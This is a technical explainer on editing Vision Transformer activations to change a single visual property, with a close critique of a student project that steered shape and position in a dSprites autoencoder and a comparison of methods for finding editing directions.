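# Editing Vision Transformer activations to change one visual property

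## What a Vision Transformer stores, and what editing one property means

A Vision Transformer (ViT) is a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of small square patches. It turns each patch into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and updates these vectors layer by layer to produce an output, which can be a class label, a summary of the image, or a new image. The vectors at a given layer for a given input are the network's activations. Researchers can pause the network at a layer, change the activations, and let it continue. A harder goal is to change only one visual property, such as an object's location or shape, and leave the rest of the image unchanged.

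Such edits could give finer control over image generators than a text prompt allows. They also test claims about what an activation encodes. If a direction in activation space represents horizontal position, then moving an activation along it should shift the object sideways without changing its size.

A plain image makes this easy to check. One example is a 224 × 224 pixel image of a white square on a black background. The square is 32 pixels wide and unrotated, with its left edge at pixel 64 and its top edge at pixel 96. Five properties describe it: shape, size, rotation, and the x and y coordinates of its centre. Whoever draws the image sets all five, so it is clear which of them an edit has changed. The dSprites dataset, a common benchmark, consists of simple shapes drawn this way.

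### One image through the network

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) set out the standard design. Its base model cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, giving a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. A learned linear map turns the colour values of each patch into a vector of 768 numbers, called the patch token. The example square fits the grid exactly, filling four patches and leaving the other 192 plain black. Identical patches produce identical vectors, so at this stage the network has four copies of a "white" vector and 192 copies of a "black" one, and no vector contains information about where its patch was in the image.

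Position embeddings supply each patch's location. The network adds to each patch token a learned vector that belongs to its cell of the grid. These vectors start with no information about the two-dimensional layout, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, neighbouring cells have similar embeddings and a pattern of rows and columns appears. The embeddings matter only moderately for ordinary photographs: without them, accuracy on a small-sample ImageNet classification test fell from about 64% to 61%. They matter far more for the white square, because nothing else can make attention treat two identical patches differently, as *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) shows from the equations.

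In addition to the 196 vectors, the model stores one more, called the CLS token. It starts with the same learned values for every image, so it contains no information about the square until later layers add some.

Each of the base model's twelve layers then applies attention, followed by an MLP (a small two-layer network). Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, the network compares that token's query vector with the key vectors of all tokens, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to sum the tokens' value vectors. Twelve attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. The MLP then processes each token separately.

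Both steps add their output to the token rather than overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back, and that output stays there unless a later layer removes it. The paper is about language models, but a ViT has the same additive structure.

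After the last layer, a classifier uses only the CLS token, not the patch tokens. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) compared how much of each token a layer passes on with how much it adds. In the first half of the network, layers add little to the CLS token and a lot to the patch tokens. In the second half, the pattern reverses. An edit to the CLS token in an early layer therefore probably changes a vector that contains little about the image yet.

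### Three kinds of model

Classifiers and other encoders turn an image into scores or vectors. Some are trained on class labels, some to match images with captions (CLIP), and some to match the output of another copy of themselves across different views of an image (the DINO family). Because none of them produces a picture, a researcher who wants to see what an edit did needs a separate image decoder, a network that turns activations back into pixels. The researcher then has to work out which of the two networks caused what appears in the decoded image.

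Masked image models learn by filling in hidden patches. In an early version, Dosovitskiy and colleagues corrupted half of the patch tokens, mostly by replacing them with a learned placeholder, and trained the network to predict the average colour of each corrupted patch from a palette of 512. If a hidden patch lies inside the white square, the network has to predict its colour from the visible patches nearby, so this training favours tokens that carry information about their surroundings. Later models such as MAE and SimMIM predict the missing pixels instead of an average colour, which gives them a built-in but rough way to turn activations into a picture.

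A diffusion transformer (DiT) generates an image by starting from noise and running the same network many times, removing some of the noise at each step. An activation in a DiT therefore has a timestep as well as a layer and a token. For example, *Representation by Design in Generation* (2026) reads the CLS token of one such model after block 18 and the 16-by-16 grid of patch tokens after block 20, both at one chosen timestep. Because the model outputs an image, researchers don't need to train a separate decoder on its activations. But they must choose the steps at which to edit, and the remaining steps may undo or add to the change.

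### The edit itself

In its simplest form an activation edit is

h′ = h + d

where h is the activation of one token at one layer, d is the vector that the researcher adds, and h′ is what the rest of the network receives. The residual stream is itself a sum, so adding d after layer 6 has exactly the effect that layer 6 would have had if it had written d in addition to its normal output. Later layers may then amplify d, ignore it or cancel it.

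The methods differ mainly in how they choose d. A steering direction is one fixed vector used for many images and scaled to set the strength of the change. In activation patching, d is another image's activation minus h, so h′ is a copy of that activation. Other methods copy only part of the other activation. For example, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies language models, compares the original activation with a donor activation on a handful of learned features and adds only those differences, multiplied by a strength λ.

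Editing pixels changes the input, and the network then computes its activations normally. *V-SEAM* (2025) does this by altering objects or attributes in the picture before the model runs. Editing weights changes the network's parameters and can affect every image it processes afterwards. *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) edits weights to correct a ViT's classification errors.

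### What a single-property edit must achieve

Suppose an edit is meant to move the square 32 pixels to the right. The square's centre has to end up at x = 112, so a shift of only 10 pixels is a partial failure even though the direction is correct. The other properties have to stay the same, so the result should still be an unrotated square, 32 pixels wide, at the same vertical position. The result also has to look like an image that could exist. Two half-bright squares, one at the old position and one at the new, fail this requirement even if their average position is correct.

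An edit can easily meet one of these requirements by failing another. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, one set of edits to GPT-2 was meant to switch which verb form the model preferred. With the standard features, these edits succeeded on none of 512 prompts, while a control edit meant to leave the verb unchanged succeeded on every prompt. An edit too weak to change anything will always look precise, so studies report some version of selectivity, the target change relative to the off-target change, though they compute it differently.

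Weight editing has a related requirement that the edited model should behave as before on unrelated images. Yang and colleagues call this locality. An activation edit meets this requirement automatically because it doesn't change the weights. Its side effects are unintended changes to other properties of the edited image.

*Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) shows how the requirements can conflict. It edits image activations inside Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes in images and writes text. After an edit from "ant" to "iPod", the model described an iPod with a "glossy, reddish-brown finish", so the ant's colour remained. After an edit from "tractor" to "revolver", the wheels, licence plate and driver also remained, and the model described a "surreal image" of a revolver modified to resemble a classic car. Keeping most of the picture fixed had made the combination implausible.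 Both results rest on captions, which give little information about shape or exact location.

A study also has to define what it means to keep the other properties fixed before it counts off-target changes. If an edit turns the square into an ellipse, "same size" could mean the same width or the same area. Rotation is harder to define, since a square turned by 90 degrees gives exactly the same pixels.

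### Probes and entanglement

Researchers test whether an activation contains a property by training a probe, usually a linear one. A linear probe predicts the property's value x from the activation h as w·h + b, where the weights w and the constant b are fitted on images whose x is known. Researchers usually score the probe with R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 if the probe does no better than always guessing the average.

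Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, drew scenes with four people and two animals and fitted linear probes for the figures' twelve coordinates. From the CLS token of DINOv3, the probes reached an average R² of 0.88. An untrained copy with random weights reached 0.66 once they tuned the probe's settings, because a wide enough random network transforms its input in so many ways that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth property. The 0.88 is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that the network represents location along neat directions. They also measured the reverse relationship and found that the twelve coordinates account for 18% of the variation in the CLS token. On dSprites, which is much closer to the white square, the pretrained encoder's probes reached an R² of only 0.42, against 0.16 without training.

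A probe can be used to edit h by adding a positive multiple of w. This always raises the probe's prediction, because w·(h + αw) = w·h + α|w|². But the rest of the network may not respond as if the square had moved, because it may get location from other directions or not use location at all.

An edit may also change properties other than the one it targets, which is called entanglement. With linear probes for x and size, adding d to the activation shifts their readings by w(x)·d and w(size)·d, so the size reading changes unless w(size)·d is zero. A researcher can choose d to make that product zero, but this keeps only the probe's size reading fixed, and the decoder may respond to something else. Entanglement can also come from the data. If large squares mostly appeared on the left in the training images, a probe for x will partly track size. Or the activations may lie on a curved surface,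 in which case the direction that moves a square near the centre is the wrong one near the edge. Kutluozen and colleagues predict, but did not test, that directions from such representations will work on familiar images and degrade on new combinations of properties.

### Why location is a special case

The CLS token has no position in the patch grid, so to represent the square's location there, the network must encode x and y in the token's 768 numbers, along with shape, size and everything else. *TraceCLIP* (2026) writes attention's update to the CLS token as a sum with one term for each head and each source patch. The order of the terms doesn't affect the sum, so the update carries location only because the position embeddings make a white patch on the left contribute something different from a white patch on the right. Once the CLS token encodes location, adding a single vector could in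 principle change it, as with any other property.

Patch tokens also carry location through which of them contain the square. Suppose a researcher wants to move the white square 16 pixels to the right, which is one grid cell, by editing the tokens right after the network has formed them. The square leaves column 5 of the grid, still covers column 6, and enters column 7. The two tokens it leaves need the vector (black − white), the two it enters need (white − black), and the other 192 need no change. These vectors add up to zero, so the edit has no part common to all tokens. Adding a single vector to every token can't reproduce this edit, because it leaves the difference between any two tokens unchanged.

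Adding the same vector d to every token might still affect later layers. Ignoring normalisation, the attention score between a receiving token i and a source token j is h(i)·M·h(j), where M is a learned matrix. Adding d produces three extra terms. Two are the same for every source and cancel when the network turns scores into weights. The third, d·M·h(j), remains, and because h(j) includes a position embedding, this term could increase attention to sources on the right-hand side. Experiments would need to test whether this ever has the effect of moving the square.

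A token's location is different from an object's location. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) splits each patch token into an overall average, an average for its grid cell, and a remainder specific to the image. The cell's average is the same for every image, so it cannot encode where a square is in a particular image. The square's location depends on which tokens have a square-like remainder. The same distinction applies to probes. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026), a study of robot-control models, predicts where objects are from the whole token grid, shrunk to four by four cells, and what an object is from the single token at its patch.

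Patch tokens also encode some location information in their values. Kutluozen and colleagues averaged all the patch tokens of DINOv3 into one vector, which discards their arrangement, and their probes still reached an R² of 0.82. A thorough edit may therefore have to change both the arrangement of the tokens and the coordinates encoded in them, since changing only one can make the two inconsistent.

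How much of the spatial arrangement survives depends on the layer and the training. In *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition*, probes identified a token's grid cell almost perfectly in early layers but with only about 20% accuracy in the deepest ones. DINOv2 kept this information longer than a ViT trained on labels. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* found that even final-layer patch tokens mostly resemble the image patch at their own location, though less so in models that classify from the average of all tokens. A token can still resemble its patch after its position has become hard to decode. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) concluded that the tokens mix their information in the last layer, after which a single patch token was enough to classify 75.75% of validation images correctly. By then the tokens hold much the same information, so an edit that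 depends on which tokens carry the square has to be made earlier.

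## Changing shape and location in a small ViT autoencoder

*Editing Neuron Hidden Activations for Specific Visual Properties in ViT*, a 2024 course project by the Stanford students Sun and Yuan, describes an experiment very close to the white-square example. Sun and Yuan trained a small ViT and a decoder to reproduce pictures of simple shapes. They then edited the vector that passes between the two networks, trying to change only the shape or only its horizontal position. The work is unreviewed, and its description has gaps and a few contradictions, but the system is small enough to follow from input to output, and the students describe their failures openly.

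### The data and the model

The pictures come from *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017), a public dataset of 737,280 images, each 64 by 64 pixels with one white shape on a black background. The shape is a square, an ellipse or a heart. It has one of six sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions, and every combination appears exactly once.

Because the dataset is complete, no property is correlated with any other, so if an edit moves a heart and also deforms it, an imbalance in the training images can't be the reason. Completeness also means that the dataset contains the image a perfect edit should produce, so a researcher can compare the edited image with it pixel by pixel.

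Sun and Yuan's ViT has four layers with six attention heads each. It encodes the image in a CLS token of 100 numbers, which they call Z. A three-layer decoder then reconstructs the 64 by 64 pixel image from Z. The decoder doesn't receive the patch tokens, so it has to get everything, including the shape's position, from Z.

They trained the two networks together for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) to reproduce the input, mainly by penalising pixel errors. Then they froze both networks and edited only Z. Because Z is the ViT's final output, no ViT layer processes the edited vector. The experiment tests how Z is organised and how the decoder responds to changes in it, but not how a ViT's later layers would respond to an edit made at an earlier layer.

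The average loss ended at 0.0697 on the training images and 0.0689 on the validation images, so the model worked about equally well on both. The loss doesn't measure how often the decoder drew the right shape from an unedited code. Sun and Yuan don't report that rate, which would be a useful ceiling for the edits' success rate.

### Why shape needed a larger code

Their first version had a code of 10 numbers. The decoder recovered location, size and rotation from it but not shape. Changing the learning rate and using a six-layer decoder didn't help. The decoder reproduced shape reliably when the code had 100 numbers, and they concluded that 10 numbers can't convey enough information.

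The size of the code can't be a strict limit, because 20 binary digits are enough to give every image in dSprites its own number, and 10 decimal numbers can hold far more than that. More likely, the model didn't learn to use that capacity for shape.

In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) argue that a pixel-by-pixel loss rewards location most, because a shape drawn a few pixels off gets many pixels wrong. They gave a network the true properties of each dSprites image, limited how much information it could pass on, and slowly raised the limit. The network drew only the location correctly at 3.1 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), then added size at 7.3, shape at 15.4 and rotation at 23.8.

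Such shapes cover between 2% and 7% of the image, or roughly 80 to 290 of its 4,096 pixels, according to *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2016). If a network draws a heart in the wrong corner, all the pixels where the heart should be are wrong, and so are a similar number that should have been black. If it draws an ellipse in the heart's place, only the pixels where the two shapes differ are wrong. Learning shape therefore reduces a pixel loss little until the network has learned location and size.

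In both studies, shape came well after location, but the order of shape and rotation differed. Sun and Yuan's 10-number code kept rotation and lost shape, while Burgess and colleagues' network learned shape before rotation.

### A shift borrowed from face generation

For their first approach, Sun and Yuan changed shape by adding a fixed vector to the code:

Z_new = Z + nβ

Here β is the steering direction and n sets how far to move along it. The method comes from *Controlling the Output of a Generative Model by Latent Feature Vector Shifting* (Belanec, Lacko and Malinovská, 2023), which used StyleGAN3, a model that turns 512 random numbers into a photorealistic face. StyleGAN3 is a generative adversarial network (GAN), meaning it was trained against a second network that learned to distinguish its images from real ones.

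Belanec and colleagues generated faces and used a classifier to label each one for features such as eyeglasses. They fitted a linear regression to predict the label from the 512 random numbers. They then scaled the vector of regression coefficients to length one and added it to those numbers. They credit the underlying idea to Shen and colleagues, who used a different kind of linear model.

Belanec and colleagues used a linear shift as their baseline and call their linear regression approach "unsuccessful", though Sun and Yuan mistakenly describe the work as a great success for linear shifting. Their own method is a small neural network that computes a new set of 512 numbers. To train it, they used the linear shift to produce candidate pairs and kept only those where the shift had worked, meaning that the classifier found no eyeglasses before the shift and found them after it.

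Before editing, the classifier labelled 86 of the 1,000 random test faces as wearing eyeglasses. The linear shift raised that number to 306, and the neural network raised it to 540. Both methods also changed other features. The number of faces classified as male rose from 639 to 766 with the linear shift and to 836 with the network. That is about 0.58 extra faces classified as male for each extra face classified as wearing eyeglasses with the linear shift, and about 0.43 with the network. The network therefore had a stronger effect and, by this rough count, was somewhat more selective.

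Belanec and colleagues suspect that most of the generated people with eyeglasses were men, in which case a direction fitted to eyeglasses would also capture maleness. dSprites has no such correlation, so Sun and Yuan's experiment is in one respect a cleaner test of whether a linear shift can change one property alone.

### Fitting a direction for shape

Sun and Yuan limited this approach to hearts and squares. They trained a small image classifier that told the two apart in reconstructed images with 99.96% accuracy, and used its labels to fit β in four ways.

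The first was linear regression, which predicts the label Y from the code Z as Zβ + ε, where ε is the intercept. This is a linear probe, so adding a positive multiple of β to the code always raises the prediction, even if the decoder doesn't draw a square.

They also fitted a linear support vector machine (SVM). An SVM finds the boundary that separates two classes with the widest margin, while allowing some errors. A constant C sets the penalty for those errors. In a linear SVM, the boundary is flat and β is perpendicular to it, so moving along β is the shortest way across.

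The other two were an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which allows a curved boundary, and an ensemble that averaged the vectors from linear regression and the RBF SVM. Sun and Yuan searched for the best n for each method. Their formula doesn't scale β to a fixed length, so an n of 8 for one method and an n of 12 for another aren't comparable as distances.

### Why an RBF SVM has no single direction

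Using a curved boundary in this formula causes a problem, because a curved boundary has no single perpendicular direction. The RBF SVM scores a code z with the function

f(z) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(zᵢ, z) + b, where K(zᵢ, z) = exp(−γ|z − zᵢ|²)

The support vectors zᵢ are the training codes that determine the boundary. Each has a weight αᵢ and a label yᵢ, which is +1 for a square and −1 for a heart. K measures how close z is to zᵢ. It equals 1 when they coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and γ sets how quickly.

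The direction that raises the score fastest is the gradient of f. Differentiating K with respect to z gives −2γ(z − zᵢ)K(zᵢ, z), so

∇f(z) = 2γ Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(zᵢ, z) (zᵢ − z)

Each support vector from a square pulls the code towards itself, and each one from a heart pushes it away. The closest support vectors have the most influence. Because every term contains z, the direction depends on the code's current position.

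For example, suppose codes have only two numbers and there are two support vectors, a square at (1, 0) and a heart at (−1, 0), with equal weights and γ = 1. At (0, 0), both terms point right, so the gradient does too. At (2, 0), the square's term points left and is much larger than the heart's term, which points right, so the gradient points left. A fixed vector pointing right would therefore raise the score of the first code and lower the score of the second.

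*WarpedGANSpace* (Tzelepis, Tzimiropoulos and Patras, 2021) builds a GAN editing method around this dependence. Its functions are also weighted sums of RBFs. The method moves a code a small distance along a function's gradient, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and repeats, so the code follows a curved path. The paper also shows that the path is nearly straight for pairs of support vectors with opposite weights and a very small γ, because the gradient is then nearly the same everywhere.

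The same holds for an SVM. With a very small γ, every K is close to 1. SVM training also makes the αᵢyᵢ sum to zero, so the terms in z cancel and the gradient becomes 2γ Σ αᵢ yᵢ zᵢ, a constant vector. Without the factor 2γ, this is the formula for β in a linear SVM.

Sun and Yuan say they computed β for the RBF SVM from the support vectors and their weights, but they give no formula. If they used Σ αᵢ yᵢ zᵢ, their β is a good approximation only when γ is small, and they don't report γ. The widely used library scikit-learn doesn't supply an alternative, since its documentation lists feature weights only for SVMs with a linear kernel.

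So the RBF SVM's results all came from adding one fixed vector to every code. They can't show that curved paths work better than straight ones, because no code followed a curved path.

### Predicting the difference between two codes

The second approach trains a network to produce a different edit for each image, instead of using a single direction. Sun and Yuan used it to move shapes between the leftmost position (x = 0) and the rightmost (x = 31). The two images in each training pair differ only in the shape's horizontal position. Three shapes, six sizes, 40 rotations and 32 vertical positions give 23,040 pairs.

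The predictor has three layers and outputs 100 numbers, the difference to add to the original code. It receives "two sets of features", one for each image in the pair. Sun and Yuan don't say whether these are property labels or codes. Labels are more plausible, since a network given both codes could get the exact difference by subtraction.

The correct prediction for a pair is Δtrue = e_target − e_original, where e is an image's code. Adding Δtrue to the original code gives the target's code, which amounts to activation patching of the whole CLS token. Even a perfect predictor can therefore do no better than the decoder's output for the unedited target code.

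Sun and Yuan trained the predictor with a weighted sum of three losses. The delta loss is the squared distance between the predicted difference and the true one. It treats all directions in the code alike, though the decoder may not. Suppose that moving a shape across the image changes its code by a distance of 50, while a heart and a square in the same position have codes only 5 apart. A prediction that misses by 5 has a squared error of 25 against a squared distance of 2,500, or 1%, yet it could turn the heart into a square. (These distances are invented for illustration.)

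The reconstruction loss passes the edited code through the frozen decoder and compares the result with the target image, so it measures error in the image, which is what matters. But because it compares pixels, a blurred blob in the right place scores fairly well, the same weakness that already made shape hard to learn.

The triplet loss compares distances between codes:

max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + 0.5)

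Here a is the edited code, p is the target's code and n is the original code. The loss pushes the predictor away from the starting point. It is zero once the edited code is closer to the target than to the original by at least 0.5, so it stops helping well before the edit is exact.

The description of the triplet loss contains a sign error, which may also be in the program. Sun and Yuan define the edited code here as the original code minus the predicted difference. Everywhere else they add the difference, as their definition of Δtrue requires. For example, suppose each code is a single number, with an original of 2 and a target of 5, so the correct difference is 3. Adding it gives 5, and the triplet loss is zero. Subtracting it gives −1, which is 6 away from the target and 3 away from the original, so the loss is 3.5. If the program worked as described, this loss penalised correct predictions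 and worked against the other two losses. Since the shapes did often move to the right place, either the mistake is only in the text or this loss had little weight. Sun and Yuan don't give the weights.

### What the shape scores mean

Sun and Yuan scored each edit by running a second classifier, trained to recognise all three shapes, on the decoded image. An edit counted as a success if the classifier's output was the shape they wanted. This classifier was 99.14% accurate on ordinary images. They report the following success rates.

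| Method | n | Training (%) | Validation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 8 | 34.19 | 34.20 |
| Linear SVM | 12 | 38.39 | 38.8 |
| RBF SVM | 6 | 49.38 | 49.28 |
| Ensemble | 6 | 48.11 | 47.76 |
| Neural network | not applicable | 50.08 | 49.11 |

Elsewhere, the paper gives the scaling factor for the RBF SVM as 16, not 6. The training and validation figures are almost the same, so overfitting doesn't explain the low success rates.

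Sun and Yuan mention that when they used a high scaling factor, the classifier labelled the distorted results almost exclusively as hearts. An edit that ruins the image could therefore count as a success whenever the target was a heart. This makes random guessing among the three shapes, which would score 33.3%, the wrong baseline, although by that standard linear regression achieved almost nothing and the RBF SVM and the neural network look clearly better than chance.

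Sun and Yuan don't calculate the size of this effect, but it can be inferred. Approach 1 used only hearts and squares, and dSprites has equal numbers of both, so about half of the targets should have been hearts. A classifier that always output "heart" would therefore score about 50%, slightly more than any method in the table scored on the validation images.

The argument also holds for a classifier that sometimes gives other answers. If the edited images contain no trace of the intended target, and the classifier calls a share q of them hearts and a share s of them squares, the success rate is half of q plus half of s. This can't exceed 50%, because q and s can't add up to more than 100%. On this reading, linear regression's 34.20% would mean that the classifier called about 68% of the results hearts or squares and the rest ellipses. For the RBF SVM, it would have called about 99% hearts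 or squares. All four results for approach 1 are therefore compatible with edits that damaged the shape without steering it towards anything.

They are also compatible with partial success, since an RBF SVM that truly converted half of the hearts and half of the squares would score about 50%. The edits must have changed the classifier's input, because an edit that did nothing would leave a heart looking like a heart when the target was a square, and would score close to zero. Separate success rates for heart targets and square targets would distinguish the two explanations. If the classifier labeled nearly everything a heart, the rates would be close to 100% and 0%, whereas if the edits worked half of the time in both directions, both rates would be near 50%.

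The neural network's 49.11% is even harder to interpret. Sun and Yuan describe this network as one that moves shapes horizontally, yet the table scores it on shape. They may have trained another version to change shape, or the figure may be the share of images that kept their shape after a move, with the original shape as the target. In the second case, the figure measures an off-target change, and always answering "heart" would score only 33.3%. It would also mean that the move changed the shape in about half of the images. We shouldn't rank the figure against the other rows until we know which it measures.

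### What the edited images looked like

The pictures show details that the classifier scores don't. In one example of approach 2, a large square moved from the bottom right corner to the bottom left with its size, rotation and vertical position unchanged, but its outline was distorted. In another, a heart made the same move successfully. Sun and Yuan say the shape was usually not preserved when the location changed.

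Their two accounts of approach 1 don't quite agree. In the results, they write that the changes in shape were not systematic and looked like distortion laid over the original, whichever way they pushed the code. In the discussion, they report that shifting towards "square" produced more angular outlines, and that shifting towards "heart" often produced a notch like the one at the top of a heart. These observations suggest that β carried some information about shape, but the observations come from looking at selected pictures, and raising n to strengthen the effect distorted the images further.

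Both approaches left stray white pixels near the shape and made its edges unclear. The SVM directions also sometimes split the shape into several small pieces. Burgess and colleagues saw a related fault in a simpler setting, an autoencoder trained to reproduce a single blurred dot. When they varied its code one number at a time, the dot moved smoothly over much of the range, but at certain points a tiny change made it jump, and near those points the decoder sometimes drew two dots. A decoder learns to draw only from codes that the encoder produces. Sun and Yuan's edits may have pushed the code into gaps between those codes, where the decoder had not been trained to draw one connected shape.

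Some shapes shrank to a few dots at the correct location. Adding the reconstruction loss in approach 2 eliminated this problem but not the others. This may be because a vanished shape leaves nearly all of its 80 to 290 pixels wrong, which the reconstruction loss penalises much more heavily than a slightly wrong outline. The delta loss has no such penalty because it isn't computed from the picture.

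### Testing the authors' explanation

Sun and Yuan suggest that the properties are entangled partly because of the transformer architecture and partly because of the training loss, neither of which builds a code meant for editing. They contrast this with StyleGAN, which they say explicitly constructs a disentangled code, where separate parts control separate properties.

Higgins and colleagues provide good support for the part about the loss. They trained a variational autoencoder (VAE) on 737,280 images built from the same properties. A VAE's training can include a penalty on the amount of information in the code, and a factor β (unrelated to the steering direction) sets the strength of that penalty. With β = 0, training rewarded only accurate reconstruction, and the ten-number code was thoroughly entangled. With β = 4, one number controlled horizontal position, another vertical position,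 another size, and two controlled rotation. The other five were uninformative.

Sun and Yuan's training resembles the β = 0 case, so we should expect an entangled code. But the comparison doesn't support the part about transformers, because Higgins and colleagues used fully connected networks without attention, and a pure reconstruction loss entangled the properties there too. To show that the transformer was responsible, Sun and Yuan would have needed to train a different encoder in the same way and find that its code was easier to edit.

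The information penalty may not have preserved their shapes. Higgins and colleagues left shape out of their measure of disentanglement and left learning categorical properties to future work. They also found that disentangled codes often gave blurry reconstructions, while entangled codes often gave the sharpest. Blur matters little for location, but it removes the corners and notches that distinguish a square from a heart.

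Sun and Yuan noticed that shape often changed when they edited location, so they tried to organise the code by shape, adding a contrastive loss that pushes the codes of different shapes apart, up to a margin of 5. Shape edits still failed. One likely reason is that separating the codes isn't enough. For one vector β to turn every heart into the matching square, the step from heart to square has to be about the same at every size, rotation and position, and a loss that only increases distances doesn't require that. It may even widen the empty gaps between shapes, where an edit that falls short would land.

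The comparison with StyleGAN is weaker than Sun and Yuan assume. StyleGAN has two internal codes, the random input z and a second code W that the network computes from z. *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks* (2019) cites earlier work that found W less entangled than z, but Belanec and colleagues edited z rather than W. Their linear shift, a method that Sun and Yuan couldn't get to work either, gave eyeglasses to only about a fifth of the faces and turned many women into men.

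Sun and Yuan also don't report how accurately their regression and SVMs distinguished hearts from squares in the code. If the accuracy was poor, β was never a good direction for shape. If it was high, the code contained shape in a form that a simple model could detect, but the decoder did not respond to it in the same way. Even a direction that predicts shape well can disturb other properties because of how it was fitted.

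The largest gap in the evidence is that Sun and Yuan report no measurements of location. Their best results are shapes that moved across the image, but they don't say how many shapes did so, how close they came to the target position, or how much their size, rotation and vertical position changed. Most of this is easy to compute with dSprites, because the average position of the white pixels gives a shape's centre, their number gives its area, and the dataset contains the correct target image for each of the 23,040 pairs. Without these figures, only a handful of pictures support the claim that location often moved correctly. The project also tests only moves between the two edges, so it doesn't show whether the predictor could place a shape at a chosen point in between.

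For future work, Sun and Yuan propose a code of 300 numbers and an additional loss that penalises the predictor when a classifier doesn't recognise the intended shape. The larger code would have more room for information about shape, but wouldn't by itself separate the directions for shape from those for other properties. If the classifier still labels distorted shapes as hearts, the predictor can avoid the penalty for every heart target by drawing a distorted shape.

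## Finding a direction from labelled images

The regression vector that Sun and Yuan added to their code comes from one of several methods that use labelled images. In each, a researcher collects images with known values of the target property, runs them through the network, and saves each image's activation at a chosen layer. The methods differ in what they calculate from these activations and labels, and they can give quite different directions for the same images.

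### Three recipes

Difference of means is the simplest. To find a direction for horizontal position, a researcher averages the activations of images with the square near the right edge, does the same for the left edge, and subtracts:

d = μ(right) − μ(left)

Properties that vary independently of position, such as size, have about the same average in both groups, so they cancel. The method has no settings to tune, but it ignores all images with the square near the middle.

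Ridge regression uses all the images. It is a linear probe with a penalty on large weights. It chooses w and b to minimise the average of (x − w·h − b)² plus λ|w|², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution, which serves as the steering direction, is

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ c

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how their numbers vary together, and I is the identity matrix. The vector c lists how strongly each number in the activation varies with x.

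*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows that for a property with only two values, c points in the same direction as the difference of means. Ridge regression multiplies that direction by (Σ + λI)⁻¹, which shrinks its components along the directions where activations vary most. If λ is very large, or if activations vary equally in every direction, the multiplication changes only the length, so the two recipes give the same direction.

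A projection swap replaces one concept with another. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, used it on models that take in an image through a ViT and answer questions in text. For each concept, such as "red", they averaged the relevant tokens from images that contain it, subtracted the average over all activations, and scaled the result to length one. To turn concept A into concept B, they changed every token h to

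h′ = h − (h·v_A)v_A + (h·v_A)v_B

The product h·v_A measures how much of A the token contains. The edit removes that amount along v_A and adds the same amount along v_B. The researcher therefore doesn't have to choose a strength, and a background token with little red in it hardly changes.

For example, let v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0, 1). The token (3, 1) becomes (0, 4), which has no component along v_A. If v_B is (0.6, 0.8) instead, the token becomes (1.8, 3.4). Its component along v_A only falls from 3 to 1.8, because v_B points partly along v_A. The swap removes A completely only when the two vectors are at right angles. The swap also suits colour better than location, because moving the white square requires changing background tokens into square tokens, and a background token contains almost nothing to swap.

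### Reading a property and writing it

The vector that best reads a property from an activation is generally not the vector that best changes it. Suppose an activation h has two numbers and represents property a along u = (1, 0) and property b along v = (0.6, 0.8), so that h = au + bv. The vector u reads a poorly because u·h = a + 0.6b, which includes b. The vector r = (1, −0.75), which regression without a penalty finds, reads a exactly because r·u = 1 and r·v = 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.

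Adding r to the activation has a different effect. In terms of the two properties,

(1, −0.75) = 1.5625u − 0.9375v

so a rises by 1.5625 and b falls by 0.9375. Adding u raises a by 1 and leaves b unchanged. The reading vector tilts away from v in order to ignore b, and the same tilt pushes b down when a researcher adds it. Scaling r doesn't help, because b still falls by 0.6 for each unit that a rises.

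Neuroscientists face the same problem when they interpret decoders of brain recordings. As *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains, a decoder often gives weight to sources with no relevant signal, just to cancel noise that they share with other sources. Haufe and colleagues devised a conversion, which *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* writes as

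A = Σ W S⁻¹

The columns of W are the reading vectors, and the columns of A are the writing vectors. Σ is again the covariance of the recorded signals, and S is the covariance of the values that W reads out. If W contains the reading vectors for both a and b in the example, the formula returns u and v.

In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) use another conversion, the pseudoinverse of the probe. It gives the smallest change to an activation that moves all of the probe's readings to their target values. A probe for both a and b gives u as the direction for changing a. A probe for a alone gives a multiple of r, which also changes b. A researcher therefore needs labels for the properties that should stay fixed as well as for the one being changed.

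Edits based on a probe may not work even if the probe decodes the property accurately. Brodjian and colleagues trained a transformer (not a ViT) to predict one-dimensional views of two moving discs. Their probes decoded the discs' positions and velocities well, but edits based on those probes didn't make the model predict the view from the new position.

In several direct comparisons, the difference of means gave a better direction for editing activations than a probe's weights did. Pahde and colleagues inserted artefacts such as timestamps into medical images, so they could measure the true direction from pairs of images with and without the artefact. In a convolutional network, the difference of means was closer to that direction than the weights of a linear SVM were at every layer they tested, although the SVM separated the two groups better.

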